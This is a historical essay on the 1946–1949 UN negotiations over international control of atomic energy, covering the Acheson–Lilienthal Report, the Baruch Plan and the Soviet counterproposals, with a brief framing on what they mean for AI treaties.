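# The failure of comprehensive nuclear disarmament proposals, 1946–1960, and its bearing on international control of AI

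## Fissile material, the American monopoly and the United Nations in 1945

Between 1946 and 1960 the United States, the Soviet Union and their allies made a series of proposals to abolish nuclear weapons, or to place them and the industry behind them under an international body, with inspectors to check that every state complied. None came into force. The first, in June 1946, was the Baruch Plan, an American proposal for international ownership of the dangerous parts of the atomic industry. The Soviet Union made a counterproposal within days. Disarmament packages followed in the early 1950s, and in 1955 President Eisenhower proposed Open Skies, under which each side would have photographed the other's territory from the air. The series ended with talks in 1959 and 1960 on general and complete disarmament, the abolition of all national armed forces and weapons beyond those needed for internal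 policing.

Most of these were comprehensive schemes, meaning proposals to abolish or internationalise a whole class of weapons or technology under one agreement, with inspection. A partial measure is an agreement limited to one activity, place or weapon type. Examples are the Antarctic Treaty of 1959, which banned military bases and nuclear explosions in Antarctica, and the 1963 treaty against nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. Governments often blurred this distinction through linkage, making one measure conditional on agreement to others. For example, if a state refuses to stop testing until its rival also cuts its army, the two must negotiate over armies as well as tests.

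People who now propose treaties on artificial intelligence study the start of this period because great powers then seriously discussed how to avoid an arms race in a new technology, and influential Americans considered giving up their country's monopoly on it (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021, *International Control of Powerful Technology*). Zaidi and Dafoe also warn that the cases differ, since private firms lead AI development and outsiders can verify a nuclear test more easily than work on AI.

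### From uranium ore to a bomb

A nuclear explosion needs a material whose atoms split when neutrons strike them and release enough new neutrons to split further atoms in a runaway chain reaction. The weapons of the 1940s used uranium-235 and plutonium-239. In arms control, "fissile material" means highly enriched uranium or plutonium, both of which are made from uranium ore.

The uranium that mills extract from mined ore will not explode, because about 99.3 per cent of it is uranium-238, which cannot sustain a chain reaction. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, the isotope that can, from its natural level of about 0.7 per cent. The two isotopes behave alike in chemical reactions and differ in mass by little more than one per cent, so an enrichment plant has to separate them by weight, repeating the process many times. At Oak Ridge, Tennessee, wartime engineers pumped a uranium gas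 through thousands of porous barriers and also bent beams of charged uranium atoms in magnetic fields. The Hiroshima bomb used about 64 kilograms of the enriched uranium they produced, which averaged roughly 80 per cent uranium-235.

Plutonium barely exists in nature. It is made in a reactor, where uranium-238 absorbs neutrons and decays into plutonium within days. Workers then dissolve the spent fuel in acid and separate the plutonium chemically, from behind thick shielding because the fuel is intensely radioactive. The Americans did this at Hanford, in Washington State, and used about six kilograms of the plutonium in the Nagasaki bomb.

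How soon a country could build a bomb depended far more on these plants than on scientific ideas. *The Russian Nuclear Declassification Project*, by Goncharov, Komov and Stepanov, reports that Soviet leaders had intelligence on both American bomb designs and decided in 1946 to copy them as closely as possible. The Soviet government ordered a plutonium bomb to be ready for ground testing by 1 January 1948, but the test took place on 29 August 1949, about twenty months late. Spies could supply drawings but not plutonium, and the first Soviet production reactor had started up only in June 1948.

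A bottleneck of this kind makes the weapon easier to control, because the slow and costly steps happen in a few large plants that inspectors could in principle count and watch. It no longer helps once the material has been produced, because six kilograms of plutonium is only about the size of an orange, and half of it will remain after 24,000 years.

Civilian industry uses the same chain. A reactor that generates heat for electricity inevitably produces plutonium too, although operators who want the best weapon material remove the fuel early. Enrichment overlaps even more closely. Of every 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, about seven are uranium-235. Removing 825 of the other atoms leaves uranium that is 4 per cent uranium-235, a normal grade for a modern power station. Removing about 167 more brings it close to 90 per cent, which is weapon grade. The first step takes well over half of the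 separation work, so for a state with a stock of civilian fuel, most of the work is already done. No nuclear power station existed in 1945, but governments expected them, and a simple ban on atomic plants would have meant giving up that prospect.

### Who had what at the end of 1945

The United States was the only nuclear power, but it had very few weapons. The US Department of Energy's *Declassification of Certain Characteristics of the United States Nuclear Weapon Stockpile* lists the official count as two at the end of 1945 and nine a year later. The *Table of US Nuclear Warheads, 1945-2002*, from the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, estimates six for 1945. On either count, the main American advantage was the working plants at Oak Ridge and Hanford, which no other country could match. Britain and Canada had taken part in the wartime project and shared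 much of the knowledge, but neither had a bomb.

Soviet work on uranium began before the American bomb existed. In September 1942, with German armies deep inside the country, the Soviet leadership ordered the Academy of Sciences to resume research on fission and to report by the following April on whether a uranium bomb was possible. The Wilson Center's *On the Organization of Work on Uranium* (1942) reproduces the decree. Hiroshima turned this research into a crash programme. On 20 August 1945, two weeks after the attack, Stalin signed an order, translated as the Wilson Center's *Soviet State Defense Committee Edict No. GKO-9887ss/op* (1945), that created a Special Committee under Lavrentii Beria, the head of the secret police. The committee had authority over the whole programme, including uranium surveys at home, deposits in Bulgaria and Czechoslovakia, an industry to process the metal,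 atomic plants and the bomb.

In the same edict, Stalin told Beria to organise foreign intelligence on the uranium industry and atomic bombs, and forbade any Soviet organisation to demand information about the programme without special permission. According to Goncharov and colleagues, the settlement of Sarov disappeared from all published Soviet maps when the government set up its weapons design bureau there in 1946. A government that kept the programme secret from its own ministries was far from ready to admit foreign inspectors.

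The Soviet Union, however, had the advantage on the ground. Its army numbered about eleven million towards the end of the war, according to von Geldern's *Veterans Return*, and occupied much of eastern and central Europe. Both countries sent soldiers home, but the United States did so much faster. Between September 1945 and January 1946 the US Army discharged an average of 1.2 million people a month, and it shrank from more than eight million to 684,000 by July 1947, according to Epley's *America's First Cold War Army 1945–1950* (1999). The Soviet Union released some eight and a half million over three years and still had 2,874,000 in service in 1948, by the military analyst David Isby's count in the Naval Historical Center's *Stalin's Cold War Military Machine* (1991).

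| | 1945 | 1946 | 1947 | 1948 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US nuclear weapons, year end (Department of Energy) | 2 | 9 | 13 | 50 |
| US nuclear weapons, year end (NRDC) | 6 | 11 | 32 | 110 |
| US Army divisions (Epley) | 89 | 16 (June) | 12 (June) | 10 |
| Soviet divisions (Naval Historical Center) | 590 | – | – | 158 |

The division counts overstate the gap somewhat, because Soviet divisions were smaller than American ones. They also do not show what the Soviet army was for. Isby describes 1946 Soviet plans in which the forces in Germany would first fight a defensive battle, holding off an Allied attack while reinforcements arrived, though he cautions against calling the army defensive for that reason. American planners looked at how fast the Soviet army could grow. A 1946 US Army study projected that by 1948 the Soviet Union could field 84 divisions against Europe after five days of mobilisation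 and 270 after thirty.

This imbalance tied the question of atomic weapons to that of conventional forces from the beginning. The Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control* says American officials saw the bomb as their counterweight to Soviet troops in Europe and would not surrender it without adequate international controls. An agreement that abolished only nuclear weapons would have removed the United States' main advantage and left the Soviet Union's intact.

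### The question reaches the United Nations

On 15 November 1945, President Harry Truman and the British and Canadian prime ministers, Clement Attlee and Mackenzie King, issued a joint declaration in Washington (Truman Library, 1945). They conceded that no single nation could keep a monopoly on atomic weapons, and that no system of safeguards would by itself stop "a nation bent on aggression" from making them. They also wrote that military use of atomic energy depended largely on "the same methods and processes" as civilian industrial use. The Carnegie Endowment's commentary on the declaration, *Nonproliferation Turns 60* (2005), concludes that any barrier between the two uses has to rest on political bargains, because secrecy will not maintain it.

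The three leaders offered to exchange basic science at once with any nation that did the same, but they would not share detailed knowledge of industrial applications until effective, enforceable safeguards existed. The problem of staging, the order in which parties to an agreement disclose information, accept inspection and give up weapons, first appears here. Whoever moves last runs the least risk, and under the Washington formula other countries would accept safeguards before they received the industrial knowledge.

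The declaration called for a United Nations commission to work out proposals. In December the American Secretary of State, James Byrnes, took the idea to a meeting with the Soviet and British foreign ministers in Moscow. The Soviet side had put atomic energy last on a long agenda. According to the Department of Energy historians, the Soviets surprised Byrnes by accepting his text with one change: the General Assembly would create the commission, but it would report to the Security Council and answer to the Council "in matters affecting security".

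The change mattered because the two bodies vote differently. Each member state has one vote in the General Assembly, which decides by majority, or by two-thirds on important questions. In 1946 most members were politically closer to the United States than to the Soviet Union. But the Assembly can only make recommendations on peace and security, while the Security Council can bind every member of the United Nations, impose sanctions and authorise force. The Council then had eleven members, of which five were permanent (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) and six were elected for two-year terms. Article 27 of the United Nations Charter required seven votes for any Council decision. On non-procedural matters those seven had to include all five permanent members, so any one of them could veto a proposal that the other ten members supported.

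The Department of Energy historians conclude that Moscow had gained the means to halt any action by the commission that it disliked. This is true of the commission's reports, but the Soviet Union hardly needed a veto to stay out of a treaty, since a treaty binds only the states that join it. The veto would matter more once a treaty was in force. If inspectors caught a permanent member secretly making bombs, that member could lawfully block its own punishment, because the Charter requires a party to a dispute to abstain when the Security Council votes on peaceful settlement but not when it votes on sanctions or force. The United States held the same power and had also wanted it in the Charter.

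The General Assembly created the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission (UNAEC) on 24 January 1946, in its first resolution. The United Nations' *Establishment of a Commission to Deal with the Problems* (1946) records that 47 of the 51 members voted in favour, none voted against and four did not vote. The Soviet delegate welcomed the commission's creation as "the first important act of the joint efforts of the United Nations", according to a New Zealand report held by the National Library of New Zealand. Every member of the Security Council had a seat on the commission, as did Canada when it was not on the Council.

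The resolution, in the United Nations text, repeats the four tasks of the Washington declaration almost word for word. The commission was to make specific proposals for:

- wider exchange of basic science among all nations for peaceful ends;
- control of atomic energy, as far as necessary to confine it to peaceful use;
- removal of atomic weapons, and of other major weapons of mass destruction, from national arsenals;
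- safeguards, including inspection, to protect states that comply against those that cheat.

Task three made the mandate comprehensive because it aimed to eliminate the weapons, rather than only cap their number or stop their testing. Task four required some way of knowing what other states were doing. Unilateral monitoring means watching another state without its cooperation, using spies, aircraft, satellites or seismometers. There were no satellites in 1946, but unilateral monitoring could still detect an explosion. In September 1949 an American aircraft over the Pacific collected radioactive dust from the first Soviet test. Unilateral monitoring could not show how much plutonium had left a factory or where it had gone. Inspectors would have to enter the plant and check its records to learn that. Eliminating such a compact weapon required this kind of inspection, called cooperative monitoring,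 which needs the consent of the state being inspected.

The resolution gives little detail on the order of events. It keeps the principle that the work should proceed in stages, each building the confidence for the next, but omits the first two stages that Truman, Attlee and King had suggested, an exchange of scientists and then a survey of the world's raw materials. When the commission first met in June 1946, its members had not yet agreed whether the United States would give up its bombs before or after inspectors entered Soviet plants.

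## The Acheson–Lilienthal Report and the Baruch Plan, March to June 1946

The United States took five months to prepare its answer to that question. In January 1946 Secretary of State Byrnes asked a committee under Dean Acheson, the Under Secretary of State, to work out what controls would protect the country in the coming talks. Its members included Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who had directed American wartime science, and General Leslie Groves, head of the Manhattan Project, which had built the bomb. The committee passed the technical work to five consultants. Their chairman was David Lilienthal, who ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, a government power company, and their leading scientist was the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer. The other three were senior managers from a telephone company, a chemical company and General Electric. The consultants finished their report on 16 March,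 and the State Department published it twelve days later as a basis for public discussion, without adopting it as policy. It soon became known as the Acheson–Lilienthal Report.

### Why inspection alone would fail

In 1945 most people who wanted to control the bomb imagined a ban under which each country would keep its own atomic industry, promise not to make weapons and let foreign inspectors check. Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946) began from the same idea in *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* and concluded unanimously that it offered no prospect of security.

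Power reactors also make plutonium, so a state could lawfully hold the material for a bomb under a simple ban. Inspectors would have to judge what the state intended to do with it. No single check was reliable enough, so they would have to follow the material through every stage from the mine onwards.

The consultants estimated that one enrichment plant of the Oak Ridge type would need 300 inspectors. They would have to check people as well as meters, and to know where a country's scientists, and probably its students, were working. Americans would hate this as much as anyone. Good scientists would not want the job, which offered a motive "pathetically inadequate to their immense and dreary task". Those who took it would fall behind the research they were supposed to police, and so could not search intelligently for a factory that used a principle they had never heard of.

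Rivalry worried the consultants even more than these practical problems. A government that suspects its neighbour of cheating has a reason to start secret work of its own. Inspectors cannot remove this suspicion while every state owns plants that it could use to make weapons in a crisis.

The Acheson–Lilienthal Report therefore proposed to take the dangerous plants out of national control. An international Atomic Development Authority would own the world's uranium and thorium, run the plants that made fissile material, and carry out its own research. Inspectors would no longer have to guess at intentions, because it would be illegal for anyone else to have a uranium or thorium mine or a plutonium reactor. The report called the opening of such a mine a "red light", meaning that other states could act at once, without waiting for proof that the ore would go into bombs. The Authority would also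 find it easier to recruit, since its staff would build reactors and make discoveries as well as look for violations.

Inspectors would still have to search for secret mines and plants. The consultants thought the search manageable because, on the evidence they had, rich uranium deposits occurred only in unusual geological conditions. They also argued that a complete programme, from mine to bomb, would be too large to hide. *The Baruch Plan* (Wu, 1972), a study for the US Congress, reports that Conant and Groves were less sure and thought the draft gave inspection too little weight. *The Race to Nonproliferation* (Summerscales, 2026) points out that the geological assumption had failed by the 1950s, when prospectors had found so much more uranium that controlling the mines was no longer workable. A state with an unknown deposit could have begun a secret programme without triggering the first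 warning.

### Dangerous and safe activities

The consultants wanted the Authority to run only dangerous activities, because they thought neither governments nor companies would let it run everything. They called an activity dangerous if it was, or could easily become, a step towards a bomb. Such activities included mining and enriching uranium, making plutonium and researching atomic explosives. Thorium came under the same rule. It cannot sustain a chain reaction by itself, but a reactor started with uranium can convert it into uranium-233, another explosive material.

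States and companies could carry on safe activities under licence, such as running small research reactors, producing radioactive materials for medicine and science, and operating some power stations. The power stations were the difficult case because they needed fissile fuel, and a country with enough of it could try to make a bomb.

The report's solution was "denaturing", or mixing fissile material with another isotope of the same element so that it still works as reactor fuel but is hard to use in a weapon. To recover weapon material from denatured uranium, a state would need an enrichment plant, which only the Authority could lawfully have.

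Denaturing works better for uranium than for plutonium. Uranium-235 diluted with enough uranium-238 will not explode unless someone enriches it again. The equivalent contaminant for plutonium is plutonium-240, which gives off stray neutrons that can start the chain reaction too early and weaken the explosion, but do not prevent it. In 1962 the United States successfully tested a device made with reactor-grade plutonium.

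Doubts about denaturing appeared almost immediately. On 9 April 1946 the State Department (1946) announced that Groves had brought together leading Manhattan Project scientists to review how much safety it provided. The consultants had warned that new techniques might defeat denaturing. Wu concludes that American policy rested on a technical forecast that nobody had yet demonstrated in practice 25 years later. If the forecast was wrong, many power stations would move from the safe list to the dangerous one, and the Authority would have to run a much larger share of each country's electricity supply.

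### What a seizure would give away

International ownership could not stop a government from sending soldiers into a plant on its own territory, but the consultants expected the other states to have time to respond. The Authority would keep no stockpile of finished bombs, so a government that seized a plant would still have to produce or purify the material and then build the weapons. According to Wu, they estimated that this would take about a year. One of the drafters imagined a dictator in "Ruritania" who throws out the international staff and sets his own scientists to work. In this scenario, the other members go to war with conventional weapons, and the plant is their first target.

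The plants would also be spread around the world, so a state that seized those on its own soil would know its rivals could do the same. Bernard Baruch, the American delegate, acknowledged a drawback of this arrangement when he presented the plan to the UNAEC. In *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he estimated that a country starting from nothing might need several years to make a bomb. Once the Authority had built plants in several countries, a state that seized one might need only twelve months, or much less if it had prepared in secret. The scheme would have given other states a much clearer warning than national programmes did, but the warning would quite possibly have come later.

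### Why Truman chose Baruch

President Truman named Baruch to the post on 18 March, before the public had seen the Acheson–Lilienthal Report. Baruch was a 75-year-old financier who had advised presidents of both parties. He had no background in atomic energy, and some who had worked on the report thought him unqualified.

Truman needed Baruch to win support in Congress, since any treaty would require Senate votes. Senators had already demanded assurances that the administration would release no atomic information without safeguards, and the discovery of a Soviet spy ring in Canada in early 1946 made them more suspicious. According to Wu, the chairman of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee promised to confirm Baruch without a hearing once Baruch had stated in writing that there would be no treaty and no disclosures without safeguards.

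Baruch's standing also allowed him to insist on his own terms. He complained that publication of the report threatened to make him a "messenger boy", and he obtained a promise that the administration would consider his views. He chose his own advisers, including the bankers John Hancock and Ferdinand Eberstadt and the mining engineer Fred Searls. Acheson's committee and the consultants declined to continue under him, partly because they wanted to be free to object in public. As a result, the people who best understood the technical plan had only occasional influence on its final form.

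### What Baruch changed

Baruch kept the central idea of an Authority that would run the dangerous activities. His most important addition was punishment, which the consultants had left out. They expected that a serious violation would lead to war, but they considered the arrangements for it a political matter outside their competence. Baruch told the UNAEC on 14 June that the treaty should fix penalties in advance for five offences:

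- possessing or using an atomic bomb illegally;
- possessing or separating material suitable for a bomb illegally;
- seizing a plant or other property that the Authority owned or licensed;
- wilfully interfering with the Authority's work;
- setting up or running a dangerous project without a licence, or in breach of one.

Baruch wanted "immediate, swift, and sure punishment", and suggested that the United Nations could hold individuals responsible on the principles of the Nuremberg trials. He did not specify the penalties, saying only that they could be as serious "as the nations may wish". Wu cites evidence that he knew the ultimate penalty might have to be war.

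Baruch therefore also proposed that a permanent member of the Security Council should not be able to veto its own punishment. "There must be no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements," he said. He limited the exception to atomic energy and did not say how large a majority would be needed to order punishment. Under an American memorandum the following month, the Security Council would decide, without a veto, how to respond to serious violations, and the Authority would handle lesser matters itself.

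On ownership, though, Baruch asked for less international control than the consultants had. They wanted the Authority to own the mines. Searls doubted that anyone could manage all the world's deposits this way, and mining executives warned Baruch of trouble over wages and mixed nationalities. Hancock objected that many mines produced uranium only as a by-product of other metals, so an international owner would control a large part of some countries' economies. Baruch therefore proposed that the Authority have "dominion" over uranium and thorium, a word vague enough to allow licensed private or national mines. A later American memorandum clarified that the Authority would still own all the uranium and thorium the mines produced.

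This weakened the warning system the consultants had designed. Any mine outside the Authority is a violation if only the Authority may mine uranium, but if companies may mine under licence, inspectors have to check whether all the ore reaches the Authority. That brings back some of the bookkeeping the consultants had hoped to avoid. Baruch also told the UNAEC that the public had overestimated denaturing, and he showed less enthusiasm than the consultants for national atomic programmes.

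The Acheson–Lilienthal Report and the Baruch Plan differed over what should follow a violation. The report's consultants thought a treaty could provide no more than a clear warning, while Baruch thought it also had to promise a response. Summerscales describes the report as trust-based and the plan as driven by enforcement. This is accurate about punishment but overstates the overall contrast, because the consultants rejected reliance on national good faith in their opening pages and included inspection in their scheme.

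### Who would give up what, and when

Baruch took most of his plan for the order in which the United States would give up its monopoly from the letter Acheson's committee had sent with the report in March. The table combines the stages in that letter with the terms of his speech.

| Stage | The United States would | Other states, including the Soviet Union, would | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negotiation and ratification | disclose the theory needed to judge the proposals | disclose nothing specified | None |
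| Authority set up | disclose most other scientific knowledge; open its ore deposits to survey | disclose what the Authority needed; open their ore deposits to survey and accept its dominion over them | None, but the survey comes early |
| Authority takes over production | disclose industrial know-how; hand over its plants | hand over any dangerous plants; run others only under licence | None |
| Authority takes over explosives research | disclose how to build a bomb | leave all such research to the Authority | None |
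| Whole system working, with punishments in force | stop making bombs; dispose of existing ones under the treaty | remain under the same controls | None |

The committee estimated that the first disclosures might save a well-equipped country up to a year in a five-year effort to build a bomb. Later disclosures, especially of industrial know-how, would be worth much more, and the United States would release them only as the Authority became ready to use them.

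The end of bomb-making is in the last row because Baruch made it depend on an "adequate system" already being in "effective operation". He gave no date and did not say who would decide that the system was adequate. Acheson's committee had also left the timing open. The committee wrote in its letter that the United States would have to stop making bombs "at some stage", and left the American government to choose when, in light of world events. In his speech, Baruch said only that existing bombs would be "disposed of". The treaty would have to settle whether the Authority received whole bombs or only their fissile material.

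The United States could therefore keep adding to its stockpile throughout the negotiations and for an unknown period afterwards. American officials wanted this for several reasons. Bush pointed out that, after American demobilisation, a sudden transfer would leave the Soviet Union militarily superior. Acheson expected crises with Moscow that might wreck the scheme halfway through, and wanted the United States to keep its lead until other countries had shown good faith at each step. Groves wanted the stages spelled out so that Americans could see where they would stand "if someone suddenly doublecrossed them".

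The consultants had not wanted to write about stages. Wu reports that they thought it bad tactics to imply distrust of other countries before talks had begun, and that they agreed to write the section mainly because someone else would if they refused.

### Wallace's objection to the order

Henry Wallace, the Secretary of Commerce and a former vice-president, attacked this sequence in a letter to Truman on 23 July 1946, which became public in September. He argued that the Soviet Union's only two bargaining advantages were that the United States did not know how far Soviet atomic research had advanced or how much uranium and thorium the Soviets had. The plan asked Moscow to disclose this information at the start, while the Americans kept their bombs, factories and air bases and decided later whether to proceed. Wallace wanted a treaty that bound the United States to disclose its knowledge and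 destroy its bombs at a fixed time, or in return for specified actions by others.

Baruch replied that Wallace had misunderstood the proposal, because the treaty would settle the stages in advance and the United States could not change them at will. His speech supports him on this point, since he proposed that the stages be "specifically fixed in the charter" of the Authority, or that the charter set out how to move from one to the next. An American memorandum in July added that the charter would state when, and on what conditions, atomic weapons became illegal.

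Fixing the stages by treaty answered the charge that Washington would be free to change its mind, but not the complaint about their order. The ore survey still came near the beginning and the bombs came at the end. The Americans would have given something up in the survey, since they controlled access to the richest known ore, from the Shinkolobwe mine in the Belgian Congo, but the Soviet Union would have lost more. Wu cites the historian Adam Ulam's view that the Soviet government regarded Western ignorance of its real condition as one of its greatest assets, because the war had left the country so weak. If the scheme had collapsed after the survey, the United States would still have had its bombs, but foreign surveyors would already have seen the Soviet Union's condition.

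Wallace did not show how a fairer order of steps could have been safe for the United States. If the United States had destroyed its bombs first and the Soviet Union had then refused inspection, the Americans would have lost their main counterweight to the Soviet army and gained no information in return. A fixed timetable would have reduced the uncertainty, but one side would still have had to go first.

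### Whether the veto mattered

Acheson, Lilienthal and their colleagues unanimously opposed Baruch's proposed punishments when the two groups met before the speech. They thought the idea politically unworkable at the time and told him that no treaty could provide absolute security. Acheson's main objection was that a vote would decide nothing once a great power had broken the treaty. If the Soviet Union began to make bombs, the other states would decide for themselves whether to fight, regardless of a veto or a majority vote. The newspaper columnist Walter Lippmann also argued that the veto was a false issue, since punishing a great power meant going to war with it, whatever the Security Council's rules were.

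Baruch believed that a treaty without sure punishment was worthless. He told the UNAEC that a country giving up a winning weapon needed "more than words to reassure it", and that states had tried simple renunciation before and it had failed. He named no example, but his audience would have known the Kellogg–Briand Pact of 1928, whose signatories renounced war without any means of enforcement. He also argued that if a seized plant could yield a bomb within a year, governments could not spend months discussing whether to respond.

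Baruch had a reasonable case that agreement in advance would speed up the response to a violation and make a violator less confident of escaping it. His case for abolishing the veto was weaker. Article 51 of the Charter allows states to defend themselves, alone or together, against an armed attack, and the American memorandum on the subject suggested that the atomic treaty might widen the meaning of "armed attack" to cover some of the preparations for one. Under such a clause, states could have acted against a violator without asking the Security Council, where the veto applied.

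The American record on the veto also weakened Baruch's position. Wu recounts that American officials had looked for ways around the veto while drafting the Charter. They gave up because the administration would not let other countries vote to send American forces into an unknown future war, and they knew Congress would not either. Baruch was now asking the Soviet Union to accept a similar risk, in a Council where most members were closer to Washington.

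Bernhard Bechhoefer, who worked on arms control at the State Department, thought the demand allowed Moscow to oppose the plan "for the wrong reason". Soviet delegates could justify a refusal by defending the Charter, which was a respectable position, and say less about whether they would admit inspectors. The change also added little to enforcement.

### How far Washington wanted the plan to succeed

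American officials had different aims. Oppenheimer hoped joint work on atomic energy would break down barriers between countries. McCloy, the former Assistant Secretary of War on Acheson's committee, wondered whether the plan might open up Soviet society, but Acheson doubted an atomic agreement could settle the larger quarrel with the Soviet Union. Baruch had wanted to propose abolishing all weapons. Byrnes told him this would be a serious mistake, and Wu suggests that Baruch may have insisted on punishments for violations partly because he had to give up the wider proposal.

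American military leaders were divided on sanctions and cautious about the rest of the plan. When Baruch consulted the Joint Chiefs of Staff, General Dwight Eisenhower and Admiral Chester Nimitz doubted that sanctions would be effective or acceptable, while General Carl Spaatz of the air forces supported them. Eisenhower also wrote to Baruch in June that the bomb deterred aggression while it was in American hands, and warned against hurrying into an agreement to abolish it. The chiefs' views played no part in the discussions that settled the proposal, but the plan set no dates, which suited officers who wanted to keep the bomb for the time being.

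Truman approved the plan, including the end of the veto on punishment, and in July he wrote to Baruch that "we should not under any circumstances throw away our gun" until the rest of the world could not arm against the United States. Under the terms of Baruch's speech, the United States would also keep its bombs until the controls worked. But read strictly, Truman's condition was one that no inspectors could meet, because they can never be certain that nobody anywhere is able to arm.

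Many officials also believed that they would lose little if the talks failed. In 1945 Groves had thought that the Soviet Union might need twenty years to build a bomb, while Bush and Conant expected three or four. Byrnes told Baruch that the Russians did not know much about atomic energy. Anyone who accepted Groves's figure could expect a long American monopoly even if the talks failed. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949, about when Bush and Conant had expected.

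Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act in July 1946. The act gave any future international agreement precedence over the act's provisions, but it also forbade the exchange of industrial atomic information with other countries until Congress declared that effective safeguards existed.

Zaidi and Dafoe judge that by the middle of 1946 the administration had given up any hope it had of international control. Oppenheimer later called the Baruch Plan "a negotiating position, not a basis for agreement" (quoted by Summerscales). His description fits how the Americans prepared the plan. Wu found that Acheson's committee and the consultants said very little about what the Soviet Union would need to accept an agreement, and that officials treated acceptability as secondary to effective control. The Americans would probably have welcomed an agreement on their own terms, but there is much less evidence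 that they were willing to set a date for ending their monopoly to get one.

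## The Soviet counterproposal and the end of the atomic talks, 1946–1949

Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, replied on 19 June 1946, five days after Baruch's speech. He proposed that states first ban atomic weapons and destroy the existing ones, and only then settle how to check compliance. He directly answered only one part of the American plan, rejecting its proposal to end the veto over punishment.

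Gromyko set out the ban in a three-page treaty, the *Draft international convention to prohibit the production and employment of weapons* (1946). Members would promise never to make, hold or use atomic weapons, and would destroy any they had within three months. A press report from the same month, *Russian Views on Atomic Energy*, adds that they would have six months to pass laws with severe penalties for violators. Zaidi and Dafoe note that the draft classed a violation as a crime against humanity but left the penalty to each country's own law.

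Gromyko also asked the UNAEC to set up two committees, one to organise the exchange of scientific information and the other to study how to make states keep to the ban. His proposal set an exact deadline for destroying the American bombs but offered nothing on checking compliance beyond the second committee. The historian Joseph Nogee, whom Wu quotes, thought the proposal was "no plan at all".

| | American plan, June 1946 | Soviet proposal, June 1946 |
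|---|---|---|
| Sequence | Controls first; the United States gives up its bombs once the system works, with no date | Ban first; all bombs destroyed within three months; controls afterwards |
| Inspection | Free access for the Authority's inspectors | A committee to study the question |
| Ownership | The Authority owns or manages all dangerous activities | States keep their own mines and plants |
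| Enforcement | The Security Council punishes violators, without a veto | States punish violators under their own laws; the veto stays |

Each side wanted a sequence that put the risk on the other. Under Gromyko's, the United States would have destroyed its few bombs before any foreigner had inspected a Soviet laboratory. According to Wu, the Soviet side recognised that nothing could guarantee a control agreement once the ban was in place. But Soviet delegates asked how they could be sure the Americans would destroy their bombs after the inspectors had arrived, and the American delegation never gave them a date for doing so.

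Gromyko was least clear about enforcement. Shils's *The Failure of the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission* (1948) reports that in a speech on 24 July he said states should punish violations on their own territory. A week later he complained that others had misread him. The N.Z. Press Association's *Atomic Energy Control* reports him as saying the Security Council could also impose sanctions. Since he insisted on keeping the veto, the Council could have punished a small country but none of its five permanent members.

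He told the same July meeting that the Americans greatly exaggerated the importance of inspection, and that only co-operation among nations could guarantee control. He also called inspection incompatible with national sovereignty. Baruch answered in October that every treaty limits sovereignty to some degree, and that states freely accept those limits because they gain from them.

International ownership would have gone further than inspection, because foreign managers would have run mines and factories on Soviet soil. Dmitrii Skobeltsyn, a physicist who advised the Soviet delegation, expected the controlling organisation to be "in reality, probably… American" (quoted by Zaidi and Dafoe from the historian David Holloway). His expectation was reasonable at the time. Ten of the twelve countries on the UNAEC voted for the American proposals that December.

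Shils recalls that many delegates were hopeful for the first month. Gromyko had attacked only the loss of the veto, so the Americans seemed likely to consider dropping their demand to remove it if he accepted most of the control system. On 24 July Gromyko ended these hopes by rejecting the American proposals both as a whole and in their separate parts. The United States had meanwhile tested an atomic bomb at Bikini Atoll, less than a month after Baruch's speech. Wu thinks the test may have weakened Soviet belief in American promises.

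The French, Dutch and Australian delegates tried to move the discussion to technical questions, where they expected less disagreement. A committee of scientists from all the member countries reported at the start of October. It found nothing in the available scientific facts to suggest that effective control was technically impossible. The Soviet member supported the report but called its conclusions "hypothetical and conditional", because the United States had supplied most of the information and he considered that information incomplete. The scientists had deliberately not addressed whether governments would accept the controls.

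### Stalin, Molotov and the turn towards inspection

On 12 October 1946 Skobeltsyn wrote to Vyacheslav Molotov, the Soviet foreign minister, and to Beria, who ran the bomb programme. He complained that the delegation was conducting a "passive defense" and warned that its position was weak because it seemed to oppose the whole idea of verification and control. Holloway's Wilson Center essay *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* describes this letter and a set of cables between Stalin and Molotov from Stalin's personal papers.

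Events in New York soon proved Skobeltsyn right. On 22 October the UNAEC discussed a world inventory of uranium and thorium. A Soviet delegate said his country could easily take part because the state owned all its minerals. Other delegates asked whether an international body would carry out the survey. According to Shils, Gromyko eventually replied that national control was enough, which meant that each government would count its own ore. At about the same time, the Soviet diplomat A. A. Sobolev told Franklin Lindsay, an aide to Baruch, that Moscow wanted to pursue its policies "without any interference or control from the outside". The Department of Energy historians report that Lindsay concluded that even an end to American bomb production would not persuade the Soviet Union to accept inspection.

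Within a week, however, the Soviet leaders changed their public position. On 28 October Stalin told the American journalist Hugh Baillie that strict international control was necessary. This was just over two weeks after Skobeltsyn's letter, and Holloway presumes that the timing was no coincidence.

Molotov addressed the General Assembly the next day. He had cabled Stalin on 27 October with a four-point proposal for a general reduction of armaments, beginning with a ban on the military use of atomic energy. In the speech he denounced the Baruch Plan as a device to preserve the American monopoly and warned that "atomic bombs, and perhaps something else, may be found on the other side". Zaidi and Dafoe write that the attack surprised American officials because Molotov had sounded conciliatory when he arrived in New York.

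The Americans pointed out that none of the four points dealt with international control. On 7 November Molotov told Stalin about this criticism and suggested a fifth point, permanent international control within the Security Council system, with special bodies for inspection. Stalin approved it two days later. His only comment on control was that atomic energy inspectors should be separate from inspectors of other arms, because atomic inspection would be permanent and the other temporary. Late in November Molotov proposed a small wording change, which Stalin also approved.

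The cables show that Stalin and Molotov settled even details of wording themselves, which left Gromyko little room to bargain. They also show why the Soviet position changed. Molotov presented the new point to Stalin as an answer to American criticism, and Skobeltsyn had also based his argument on how the Soviet position looked. Holloway concludes that Stalin wanted to deny the United States any political advantage from its atomic monopoly, so it made sense to oppose the Baruch Plan with a coherent alternative. The offer of inspection may still have been sincere, but nothing in the cables suggests that Stalin had decided to let inspectors search the country.

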